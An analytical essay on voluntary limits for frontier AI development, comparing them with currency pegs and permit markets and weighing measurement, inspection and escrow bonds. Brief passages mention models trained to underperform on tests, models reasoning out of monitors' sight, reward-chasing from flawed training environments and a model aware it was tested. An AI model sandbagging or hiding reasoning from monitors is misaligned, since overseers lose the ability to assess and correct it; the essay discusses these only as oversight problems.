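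This result may not hold where people can observe a price. In *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*, Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski (2005) added interest rates that respond to investors' behaviour and convey their private information. They found that a crisis could again depend on beliefs alone.

### Who would gain by moving first

A currency speculator profits by selling before the others do. The people who could weaken an AI developer's limit have more varied interests.

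Rivals benefit from Larch's limit while it lasts, but a rival that expects Larch to restart soon has reason to speed up its research before then, for example by moving chips from customers to research. If the rival doubles its speed, it halves Larch's lead at once. So if Larch gives up when its lead falls to two months, the rival can end the limit as soon as the lead is down to four months. In the 12-month example, the limit would again end in month 8, instead of month 10 under gradual decline.

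When there are several rivals, each also has a reason to speed up before the others do. In some of Gan's cases, rivals slow down when one developer holds back, but they have less reason to do so if they expect Larch to return to the race. A rival would still prefer to speed up secretly, because Larch could return if alarmed.

**Investors** include lenders, who resemble depositors in a bank run. A lender that refuses early on to renew its loan gets all its money back, while one that waits may not. Shareholders who expect the share price to fall also want to sell first, but the end of the limit might raise the price, because Larch could release stronger models again. An investor who believes Larch will keep its limit and lose its lead has a better reason to sell than one who believes the limit is about to fail.

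Staff who leave early may have the best choice of jobs elsewhere, and each departure makes staying less attractive for the rest. But many employees would lose unvested shares by leaving, and some joined because the developer had promised restraint. If those people think the limit is in danger, they may do more to protect it by staying and objecting. Engineers who mainly want to work on the strongest models have less reason to stay.

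**Customers** gain little from leaving before others do. They can usually switch when a rival's model becomes better, and it doesn't matter how many others have switched first unless the rival is short of chips. Their departures would use up Larch's money faster but probably wouldn't cause a sudden collapse.

**Governments** may have the strongest reason to move early, because their leverage over a developer can shrink while they wait. A government that expects the limit to fail might impose a binding one first, which would end the voluntary promise but keep the developer restrained. A government more worried about foreign competition might instead relax its rule while the country still had a lead, because it expected the limit to fail anyway. Governments are also the holders best able to stop a run, because they can restrain the rivals that are reducing Larch's lead.

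The closest argument about AI concerns governments. In *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an online discussion of the scenario, one reader wrote that the project expects the treaty to fall apart eventually. Another asked how a stricter version of the deal could remain stable once both governments knew of an algorithm efficient enough for either to run superintelligent AI in secret. Neither argued that governments might act years earlier because they expected the collapse. Economists' models of attacks start from such an expected collapse, so the argument seems worth making about any treaty that its own supporters think is temporary.

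### Where the comparison with currencies fails

Nobody can measure a lead as precisely as a central bank can count its reserves, as the conflicting estimates of the American lead over China show. A lead can also grow again if a rival's training goes badly. These uncertainties weaken the backward reasoning, which has to start from a known final date. By the argument in Krugman's 1996 paper, they also bring back a range in which a run could happen but need not.

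The lack of a market matters even more. Someone can bet against a currency by borrowing it, selling it for dollars, and repaying the loan cheaply after a devaluation, and the sale drains the central bank's reserve. No one can borrow and sell a developer's promise, and a wager on when the limit will end would not help a rival catch up. Pressure on a limit therefore has to come from people with something else to gain. That pressure would probably build over weeks or months, leaving time for a regulator to respond or for rivals to agree on something better.

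Two differences make limits more fragile than currencies. First, a developer does not regain its lead when a panic turns out to be mistaken, whereas money that has left a currency often returns. In the 12-month example, a premature run in month 6 would leave Larch with a two-month lead, so the limit would still end in month 8. Second, the frontier has only a few large competitors. Krugman pointed out that a large enough investor might set off a crisis by selling a currency, or merely by letting people know that it was selling. One leading laboratory could have a similar effect on anyone wondering whether Larch's limit would last if it announced an enormous training run.

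The models have a mixed record even with currencies. Garber and Svensson (1994), in *The Operation and Collapse of Fixed Exchange Rate Regimes*, observed that evidence had influenced the theory of speculative attacks only slightly. Flood, Garber and Kramer (1995), in *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes*, wrote after the collapse of the Mexican peso that the standard model fails when a central bank replaces the money that an attack takes out of circulation. The formula is therefore not a sound way to predict the month in which an AI developer will break its limit, but it does suggest that a limit resting on a shrinking lead may end before the lead is gone.

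### Allowances backed by a finite reserve

Markets for pollution permits resemble the gold model much more closely. In a cap-and-trade system, a government limits total emissions and issues allowances for that amount, which companies can trade. To prevent very high prices, it may keep extra allowances in a reserve and sell them when the price reaches a set level. Companies can often save allowances for later years. If they expect the price to rise above that level once the reserve is gone, they have reason to buy the whole reserve now and store it, as the speculators do with gold.

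The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market in the north-eastern United States, held five million allowances in reserve for 2014 and offered them at $4 each. Buyers took all of them at that year's first auction. The participating states had just tightened the cap, so ordinary demand may explain much of the buying. Andrew Stocking's *Unintended Consequences of Price Controls* (2012) had already described another possible motive. Companies that need many allowances could sometimes profit by buying from the reserve even when the market price was below the reserve price, because the extra supply would make their other allowances cheaper.

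A government could auction permits for AI training in the same way. Suppose it allowed a total of 10²⁹ FLOP a year and kept permits for another 10²⁹ in a reserve, which it would sell at a fixed price if demand was high. A developer that expected permits to become scarce would want to buy from the reserve before its rivals did. The reserve would then sell out early, and developers would together hold permits for twice as much training as the government had planned for the year.

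Permits that expired after a few months would be harder to hoard. But expiry works less well for AI than for carbon, because an AI company can use its permits straight away and keep the trained model. A developer that feared a shortage might bring its largest training runs forward, which a limit should discourage. The government could instead sell the reserve in small amounts on a fixed schedule, so that no one could buy it all in a day. The price might then sometimes rise above the government's ceiling.

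A voluntary promise by one developer involves no permits that anyone could buy, so a run on it would look less like an auction. But the publicly run compute reserve that some researchers have proposed would face the allowance problem directly if it sold chips at a fixed price.

### Making early action expensive

The Greek central bank defeated an attack on the drachma in 1994 by making speculation more expensive. According to Flood and Kramer, it spent about $1 billion, roughly a quarter of its readily available reserves, during the week of 9 to 13 May. Greece then removed its last controls on short-term movements of money, and the pressure grew. The bank raised its overnight penalty rate to 185 percent. Speculators who borrowed drachmas at such rates could profit only if the currency quickly lost much of its value.

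Larch could make it more expensive for staff and customers to leave early by paying staff a bonus only if they stay until the limit ends, and by offering customers a lower price for a contract that lasts as long. Both measures would raise c in the Morris and Shin model. They would also use up Larch's money, just as the Greek interest rates hurt Greek borrowers. Neither would deter rivals, because only a government or an agreement among the rivals themselves could make it more expensive for a rival to speed up.

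### Publishing or concealing the reserve

A developer with a long lead and plenty of money has good reason to publish the figures, because they show that a run would fail. As the lead approaches the critical size, everyone can use the same figures to work out when to act. The developer might then want to stop publishing, but people would notice and could infer that its lead had shrunk.

Concealing the reserve from the start doesn't remove the problem either. Krugman's analysis suggests that speculators who don't know how determined a government is may attack early and find out from the result. Sweden's central bank defeated an attack on the krona in September 1992 with extremely high interest rates, but another attack followed, and the bank let the currency float on 19 November. A rival could test Larch in the same way, for instance by releasing a stronger model and watching whether Larch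 restarts its training.

Secrecy does more harm when a limit lapses with the developer's lead, as Anthropic's can, because nobody can contradict a developer that announces its lead has gone. It would be better if an outside body published estimates of the lead on a fixed schedule, with an honest range of uncertainty. This could make some runs on a limit happen sooner, but people are mistaken to rely on a limit that survives only because nobody can see how weak it has become.

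### Pooling reserves through a joint limit

A joint limit helps because the developers that accept it stop catching up with each other. If every serious competitor stopped, μ would be close to zero, and the lead would last almost indefinitely. If one group stayed outside, what would matter is the lead over that group. Three American companies with only three months between them might together be a year ahead of the strongest outsider. In the 12-month example, a run that removed four months would leave them eight months for safety work, whereas one company with a three-month lead would have none left.

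Pooling reserves also lets each member damage the others. In the 1960s a group of central banks combined their gold in the London Gold Pool to hold the price at $35 an ounce. France stopped contributing in 1967, and Britain devalued the pound that November. *1967 devaluation and the fall of the gold pool* describes how the pool then came under growing pressure as it lost gold. Members stopped defending the price in March 1968. Sterling's weakness had also made people doubt the dollar's link to gold, so a crisis in one currency weakened a promise that several countries had made together.

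If one developer left a joint limit on AI, the others would lose the benefit of its restraint and face a new competitor. A joint limit therefore needs a rule for what happens when a member leaves. If the rule releases everybody at once, any departure could lead the remaining members to abandon the limit too, but if it doesn't loosen the limit for them at all, developers may refuse to join.

### Announcing a partial relaxation in advance

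A run is most tempting when a limit is due to end all at once. If the limit relaxes gradually by a known rule, people gain less by acting the day before. Bryan Routledge and Ariel Zetlin-Jones proposed a similar rule in 2021 for digital currencies whose reserves cannot cover every token. As more people ask for their money back, the issuer lowers the exchange rate by a rule announced in advance. This leaves some of the reserve for those who wait, which can remove the reason to rush.

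*Designing Autonomous Markets for Stablecoin Monetary Policy* (Klages-Mundt and Schuldenzucker, 2022) sets out a rule for paying withdrawals from stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers try to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The system pays about a dollar per token until withdrawals reach a threshold that depends on the health of the reserve. After that it pays gradually less, so that withdrawals cannot empty the reserve quickly, and nobody gains by splitting a large withdrawal into small ones.

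By contrast, the issuer of TerraUSD promised to exchange each coin for a dollar's worth of a companion token, LUNA, however many holders asked. When holders rushed to get out in May 2022, LUNA became worthless, the issuer used up its Bitcoin reserve, and TerraUSD fell to a few cents.

Larch could adopt the same kind of rule. It might do no capability research while its lead was at least six months, work at a quarter of its rivals' speed while the lead was between six and four months, and work at half their speed once it fell to four. At half speed, the lead would shrink by about half a month each month, so a four-month lead would take about eight months to disappear. A rival that sped up would also cause Larch to do more capability research, which gives the rival some reason to hold back.

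Loosening a limit early to avoid a run weakens it, and a limit that loosens early enough to avoid every run might restrain very little. Molinet and Filos-Ratsikas (2026), in *A Theoretical Approach to Stablecoin Design via Price Windows*, found a similar trade-off in stablecoins that trade at fixed prices but have volatile reserves. In simulations with past prices of Bitcoin and Ether, a sufficiently rich speculator could drain the reserve within three years. An issuer could prevent this by widening the gap between the prices at which it sells tokens and buys them back, but then the token's value would fluctuate more.

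The rule also has to be firm. *Monetary Stabilization in Cryptocurrencies* (Pernice, Florian and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 24 stablecoin projects and found that about 38 percent combined a fixed exchange rate with methods that could leave them open to attack. It cites research suggesting that loosely fixed exchange rates do not last, and that a very strict link, or a policy that only smooths out short-term swings, works better. If Larch said only that it might relax its limit "as circumstances require", people would try to guess when, and each rumour could start a run. Even a precise schedule that follows only the lead has the same weakness as Anthropic's clause, since it can loosen the limit without any gain in safety.

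## Measuring the limit and detecting a breach

It is much easier to tell whether a developer has exceeded a limit on some quantities than on others, but the quantities that inspectors can measure most easily tend to be poor guides to danger.

### Four ways to write a limit

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project set out four options for slowing AI development in the United States. It intended the government to impose them, but a developer could commit to any of them on its own.

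| Option | What the developer must do | What an inspector must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Use all its compute to serve outside customers | That no chips are training models, and that the customers' work is genuine |
| Shares of compute | Use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | The total stock of compute, how the developer divides it, and what it publishes |
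| Older models for research | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago | When each model finished training, and which of its tasks count as AI research |
| Cap on risk | Keep the assessed risk of catastrophe below a set level, such as 1% a month | The models, the safeguards, the company's plans, and how its managers would respond to trouble |

Under the pause, any training is a breach, so the inspector doesn't need to calculate percentages. But the inspector has to track data as well as chips to check that nothing the customers generate is used for training.

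The second option leaves 5 percent of compute for capability research. It also avoids relying on outsiders to tell safety research from capability research, which they struggle to do. The developer would publish the code and results of everything it ran on the 25 percent. If it used those chips to improve its own models, it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. An auditor would then mostly have to check that the developer published the work, which is much easier than determining what the work was for.

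But a developer would hesitate to use its best production code in experiments that competitors could read, and the safety research might then apply less to its real models. The AI Futures Project would start with a published share of only 5 percent, exempt code that reveals a model's design, and let auditors approve other redactions case by case.

A limit on the share of compute used for capability research also allows more research as the developer acquires chips. In Gan's scenario, a racing developer puts half its compute into capability research, and its compute doubles every six months. If it cut that share to 5 percent, its research compute would return to the original amount in about 20 months. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which shortens the time to about 14 months.

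The third option relies on a date, which is hard to dispute unless the developer keeps training an old model. It is harder to decide what counts as AI research when engineers use the same model for everything from email to experiments. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to manage this with practice. It would like to exempt testing and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to abuse. The rule restrains a developer more when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then further behind the newest models.

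The fourth option comes closest to what people worry about. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company over a coming period, and the regulator would average their estimates using the same weights for every company. A developer could then move quickly when it had good evidence of safety. It would also have a reason, which a compute rule doesn't provide, to withdraw a misbehaving model or choose a slower but safer design.

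However, nobody can check an estimate of 1 percent a month against past catastrophes, the way engineers check estimates of aircraft safety against past accidents. The AI Futures Project also worries that a government could use such judgments to punish a company it disliked. Favouritism is easier to expose when the rule concerns compute, because an official would have to ignore the plain fact that chips were misused.

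### How capability rises under a fixed compute cap

None of the four options limits the compute used in a single training run, although existing laws use that measure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's latest disclosures.

Training compute used to be a reasonable guide to capability. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model, as Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* explains. Developers have since made models much more capable with synthetic data, distillation and training for reasoning after pretraining. These methods can use a lot of compute that regulators' totals often leave out.

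Better algorithms weaken the measure further. Let C be the compute that a cap allows, and let E be the amount of compute at the start of the cap that one unit can now replace. The developer's effective compute is

**C × E**

Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and E doubles every six months. After 18 months, the developer can train a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, without exceeding the cap. To hold capability constant, the cap would have to fall to an eighth, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

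Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that were the most capable anywhere, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Larch's invented limit of 10²⁸ would not have restrained a developer this efficient. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, McCandlish adds that a 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

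Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, give a rough measure of the pace. Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 in November, a rise of about 1.9 points a month. At that rate, the score would rise by 34 points during an 18-month limit. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its much stronger reasoning model o3 are 22 points apart. McCandlish said "most" models, so one of the two Fables may have exceeded 10²⁶. The pace could also easily change.

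Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without any run above 10²⁶ FLOP. But he considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. This suggests that a cap on all of a developer's research compute would restrain it more than a cap on each run.

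A regulator could also lower the cap on a schedule. Epoch AI's *capabilities index* describes a way to estimate how much progress comes from software by comparing the trend in scores with the compute that developers used. But this estimate relies on past models, so the cap would be too loose whenever algorithms improved faster than before.

### Perplexity and the dispute over it

A measure of the finished model avoids this problem because it counts gains from better algorithms as fully as gains from more chips. OpenAI's Pachocki proposed perplexity as one such measure in November.

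A language model predicts text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

**perplexity = e^(average loss)**

Researchers measure a model's loss on text that they kept out of training. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Reducing the loss to 1.9 reduces the perplexity to about 6.7.

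In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI reports losses, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity, that it measured on its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics.

Pachocki mainly argues that this number stays informative when other tests do not. By the time of GPT-4, models had largely mastered the benchmarks of GPT-2's day, and nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more surprises as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, possibly in abilities that nobody tests for yet. He also thinks AI could produce a rush of better pretraining methods as early as 2027, and that monitoring research would not keep up.

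He therefore wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". They would not pass the first limit until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Perplexity works for this because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

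Pachocki concedes that perplexity has four weaknesses. It doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses progress outside pretraining, including the large gains from written reasoning. No model can predict text perfectly, so perplexity has a floor, and that floor is unknown. As models approach it, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in ability, so a series of equally spaced limits would allow ever larger jumps in ability.

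The fourth weakness is that developers use different test texts and training data, so their losses can't be compared directly. Anthropic's loss figure for its first Claude model, from 2023, is 0.313, while OpenAI's for GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.761. Although a lower loss is better, these figures don't show that Anthropic was years ahead in 2023.

Developers divide even the same text into tokens differently. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.8 per token, with an average of four bytes of text per token, and another has a loss of 0.9 with five bytes. The second model predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token, because its loss per byte is 0.18 rather than 0.20. Using bits per byte, a similar measure, would solve that part of the problem.

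Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set, with the same tokens. The model got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But Microsoft called its access to that test set a special case, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. His first objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing the loss from pretraining. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's own models, which 机器之心 lists with their scores on Anthropic's index:

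| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. METR found a similar mismatch between loss and capability in 2026. The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall four to ten times faster, but the rise in their capability scores did not speed up as much.

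Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the loss look worse than it should. For example, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or present the test text in a format that the model had rarely seen. The model might still be just as good after reinforcement learning, and no customer would notice, because customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss. By contrast, a developer that wanted a low score on a capability index would have to weaken its product or lie about it. A limit gives developers a reason to want a bad score, while people who design tests usually guard against developers who want a good one.

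The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models and much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one awards points can teach a model to chase scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's related worry that laboratories would spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

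Kaplan supports this with automated tests for misaligned behaviour, in which lower scores are better. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model, scored 2.67. But he calls the evidence preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, where monitors cannot read it. Kaplan accepts that this happens but hopes stronger monitors will make up for it.

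The first two objections are strong enough to rule out a limit on loss alone. The third rests on four models from one company. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests, because Pachocki did not propose using loss alone, and Kaplan would keep it as an early warning alongside a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

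A capability index has problems too. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so even these scores are not strictly comparable. A developer could also train a model to underperform on tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out a hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the developer's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

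### How inspectors could find a breach

Outsiders who can test only released models learn about a breach late. By August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's, which it released in November. Its September internal model already scored higher than Fable 5.2 on the capability index. An outsider who relied on public releases would have been two or three months behind, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a lag like that can make rivals give up on restraint.

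**Embedded evaluators** work inside the company and can see unreleased models. They could verify almost anything in the table of four options, from how the developer divides its compute to which models its researchers use. Amodei says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

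OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will look for models that could covertly work against their developers. These assignments are useful, but none of them is to verify a limit on compute or capability.

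Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

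Rules about publication could matter even more. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An evaluator that knows about a breach could therefore have to report it without publishing the evidence.

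The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as auditors, because an operator can wipe their memory after an inspection to keep source code and unreleased models secret.

**Compute records** list which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. They can show the size of a training run and the share of compute that went to customers. Auditors could start using them now, but the developer writes the records itself, so an auditor would want to check them against evidence the developer doesn't control, such as electricity bills, chip deliveries and customers' payments. The records also reveal how efficiently a developer trains its models. Laboratories usually keep this secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that even Anthropic's brief disclosure would help its competitors. The developer would lose less if only a confidential auditor saw the records.

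Inspectors can get evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's own account by using network taps, which copy or measure the traffic between machines. Pretraining makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while a few chips can serve a customer, so the traffic should look different. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers. The AI Futures Project thinks taps still need rapid development, mainly for agreements between countries. A crude tap could also expose customers' private conversations.

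Whistleblowers can reveal things that meters don't record, such as an instruction to label capability research as safety work. The AI Futures Project thinks that staff interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify shares of compute, if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. This method needs no new technology, and a company that keeps its promise reveals very little, because its staff have no breach to report.

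But a whistleblower has to know what happened, recognize it as a breach, and risk their career to report it. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people may be able to notice a breach. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that protections for AI staff could win very large majorities in the new Congress, though he is less sure of this than of support for export controls.

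Cryptographic methods would protect secrets best. A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an inspector that a claim about a computation is true, such as "this run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations", without revealing the code or data. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can sign a report of which program it ran. The AI Futures Project expects that a company could defeat such tools only by tampering with the hardware in its own data centres, and considers an American company unlikely to do this.

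These tools are not yet ready to enforce a limit on a whole frontier developer. The AI Futures Project lists them among the technologies that governments or companies should fund, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also recommends faster work on verification between parties that distrust each other. Even a perfect proof covers only the chips that produce it, so an inspector still needs records of chip sales, or a whistleblower, to find an undeclared data centre.

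For a domestic limit in 2026, the practical choice is therefore embedded evaluators who can read the compute records, with protected whistleblowers as a check on both the evaluators and the records. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators backed by government enforcement should be enough within the United States.

### When everyone knows the facts but disputes the breach

An inspector's discovery leads to punishment only if the holder can show that it counts as a breach. Vague wording therefore lowers p, the chance that a breach is both detected and punished, however good the inspection is.

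Larch, in the original example, gains $1.5 billion from a breach and stands to lose $2.5 billion, so it keeps its limit only if p is at least 0.6. If inspectors would detect 90% of breaches, and the limit is a precise number so that 90% of their findings hold up, p is 0.81. The expected loss is then just over $2 billion, and Larch keeps its limit. If the wording is so vague that only half of the findings hold up, p falls to 0.45 and the expected loss to about $1.1 billion, so Larch breaks the limit.

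Better inspection cannot fix this. Even if inspectors caught every breach, p would be only 0.5. Larch's total loss would have to rise to at least $3 billion, and a larger penalty gives Larch more reason to spend money disputing the finding. OpenAI and its critics had this kind of dispute over the "critical" level, since the break-in itself was public.

Each measure can be disputed in a different way. If assessed risk is capped at 1 percent a month, three assessors might estimate 0.4, 0.9 and 2.5 percent. The average is about 1.3 percent, but the developer can say that two of the three found it compliant and that the third is an alarmist. If the limit concerns older models, the developer can argue that an experiment was safety research. If the limit is on perplexity, it may not need to argue at all, because it can comply with the wording by making its loss look worse. A limit on compute produces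 the fewest disputes, as long as the text specifies which stages of training count.

Combining measures reduces some of these problems. If Larch had to stop when either its loss or its capability score crossed a set threshold, GPT-4.5 would have triggered the loss threshold and o3 the score threshold. Larch would have to distort both numbers to avoid stopping. But combining measures also produces more false alarms, and a developer that expects them may refuse to make the promise.

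Larch could also settle likely disputes in advance by naming the test version, settings and margin of error. If its limit were a score of 180 and the test could be wrong by two points either way, it could promise to stop at 178. At the pace of Anthropic's releases between June and November, stopping two points early would give up about a month of progress.

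## Bonds, escrow and other assets the developer can lose

A holder who has proved a breach still has to make the developer pay. If Larch keeps its money until then, it can appeal, claim it can't pay, or warn that a ruinous penalty would hurt its customers. With a bond, Larch gives the money to an escrow agent, such as a bank, when it makes the promise. The agent returns the money with interest if Larch keeps the limit, and pays it to someone else if an arbiter named in the agreement finds a breach.

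### Why a developer might post a bond

A bond can benefit the party that posts it. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson 1985) models a supplier that must buy special equipment to fill an order, and a buyer that may cancel if demand turns out to be weak. The buyer can offer a "hostage", which it loses if it cancels.

Suppose the goods are equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to the buyer. The supplier spends $10 on equipment in advance and another $30 if it makes the goods. Without a hostage, Williamson's formulas give a break-even price of $50, because the buyer will take the goods only half the time. If the buyer deposits $10, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels, the price falls to $40. The buyer then takes the goods whenever they are worth more than $30, and its average profit rises from $12.50 to $14.50, even after counting the deposits it loses.

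Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, applied similar reasoning to officials who might take bribes. Suppose an official is offered a $10,000 bribe, has a one in ten chance of being caught, and would keep the money even if caught. To deter him, getting caught must cost him about $100,000. The government can arrange this by paying him more than he could earn elsewhere, so that he would lose the extra pay if dismissed. It can recover the extra pay by charging an entrance fee for the job, which works like a bond.

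Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, distinguishes three effects of a hostage. It binds the person who posts it if it is worth more to him than the extra gain from abusing trust. It may compensate the other side, and it may signal something about the person that others cannot see. Posting a hostage doesn't require a contract. A new employee who buys a house near the office makes leaving expensive, so his employer can invest in training him with less worry.

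Applying these results to an AI developer is an inference. Larch would benefit from posting a bond if others acted on its promise. For example, a regulator might hold off on a stricter rule, or rivals might feel less hurried. If nobody would behave differently, Larch has little reason to tie up the money.

### How large the bond must be

Larch keeps its limit if its gain G is no more than p(B + L), where p is the chance of punishment, B is the bond and L is its other losses. Solving for the bond gives

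**B ≥ G/p − L**

The earlier examples used a gain of $1.5 billion, but a leading developer might gain far more. If G is $20 billion, p is one half and L is $5 billion, the bond must be at least $35 billion. If the gain doubles to $40 billion, the minimum bond more than doubles, to $75 billion, because Larch's other losses stay the same.

| Gain from a breach | Smallest bond if p = 0.5 | Smallest bond if p = 0.8 |
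|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $35 billion | $20 billion |
| $40 billion | $75 billion | $45 billion |
| $80 billion | $155 billion | $95 billion |

Better inspection is therefore worth a lot of money to an honest developer. In the first row, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 frees $15 billion of Larch's capital.

### Keeping up with a growing gain

A fixed bond deters a breach less as the gain from breaching grows. If Larch's gain starts at $20 billion and doubles every year, a $35 billion bond is just large enough on the first day and too small after that. A $75 billion bond stays large enough for a year.

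Larch could deposit enough at the start for the whole term, but that would be expensive. If its cost of capital is six percentage points above the escrow account's return, a $75 billion bond costs it $4.5 billion a year.

An indexed bond rises automatically with something observable, such as Larch's stock of chips or its market value. Chips are probably the better index. If a rival catches up, Larch's market value may fall just as its temptation to break the limit grows, and a bond tied to market value would then shrink when a larger one was needed.

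With topping up, a periodic review sets the amount in escrow. This amount can follow the gain from breaking the limit more closely, but the review may come too late. Suppose the reviewer waits until the gain has reached $40 billion and then asks Larch to add $40 billion to its original $35 billion. Larch can refuse, or can agree while secretly breaking the limit. With only $35 billion in escrow, a secret breach would bring it $40 billion at an expected cost of $20 billion.

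Staged deposits avoid this if each payment brings the escrow to at least what the developer could gain by breaking the limit before the next payment is due. In the example, Larch would deposit about $52 billion at the start, then raise the total to $75 billion after six months and $108 billion after a year. Anyone can see whether Larch has made a payment, so the agreement could require it to forfeit everything already in escrow if it misses one, without an investigation. This seems the best of the three methods, though it relies on a forecast of the gain. If the forecast proved too low, an index could correct the later payments.

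The money should also stay in escrow for some months after the limit ends. Otherwise Larch could break the limit near the end and collect its deposit before anyone found out.

### What the developer could deposit

| Asset | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or government bonds | Everyone knows what it is worth | Expensive to tie up, and tempting to whoever would receive it |
| The developer's own shares | A large bond needs no cash | They may be worth little if the developer is in trouble |
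| Compute in someone else's data centre | The developer can keep using it | The owner of the data centre may not want to cut off a customer |
| Model weights | Very valuable to the developer | Easy to copy and dangerous to hand over |
| Legal protection | Costs nothing to deposit | It exists only if a legislature creates it |

Cash works best in Williamson's simple model, but he warns that a recipient who would profit from a breach may try to contrive one, perhaps by withholding information or relying on a technicality. He compares this to a king who loves two daughters equally and has to give one up as a hostage. The king should offer the uglier one, because the other side will have less reason to keep her.

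Parisi (2017) uses the same comparison to distinguish a hostage, which matters to the giver but is worth little to the taker, from collateral, which both sides value about equally. A hostage has the drawback that outsiders may not be able to tell how much the giver values it.

Model weights make a poor hostage, even though they seem excellent by this test. Larch could deposit a copy and keep using the original, so it would lose nothing unless forfeiture meant deleting every copy, which nobody can yet verify. Publishing the weights would hurt Larch, but it would also give everyone a dangerous model.

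A developer can post a very large bond by pledging shares. If Larch were worth $700 billion, new shares equal to about 5 percent of the company would cover a $35 billion bond. The existing owners, who choose the board, would bear the loss. Investors might welcome a breach that brought a better model to market, which would raise the value of the shares and therefore the penalty. But a regulator that received the shares would own part of the company it was supposed to restrain.

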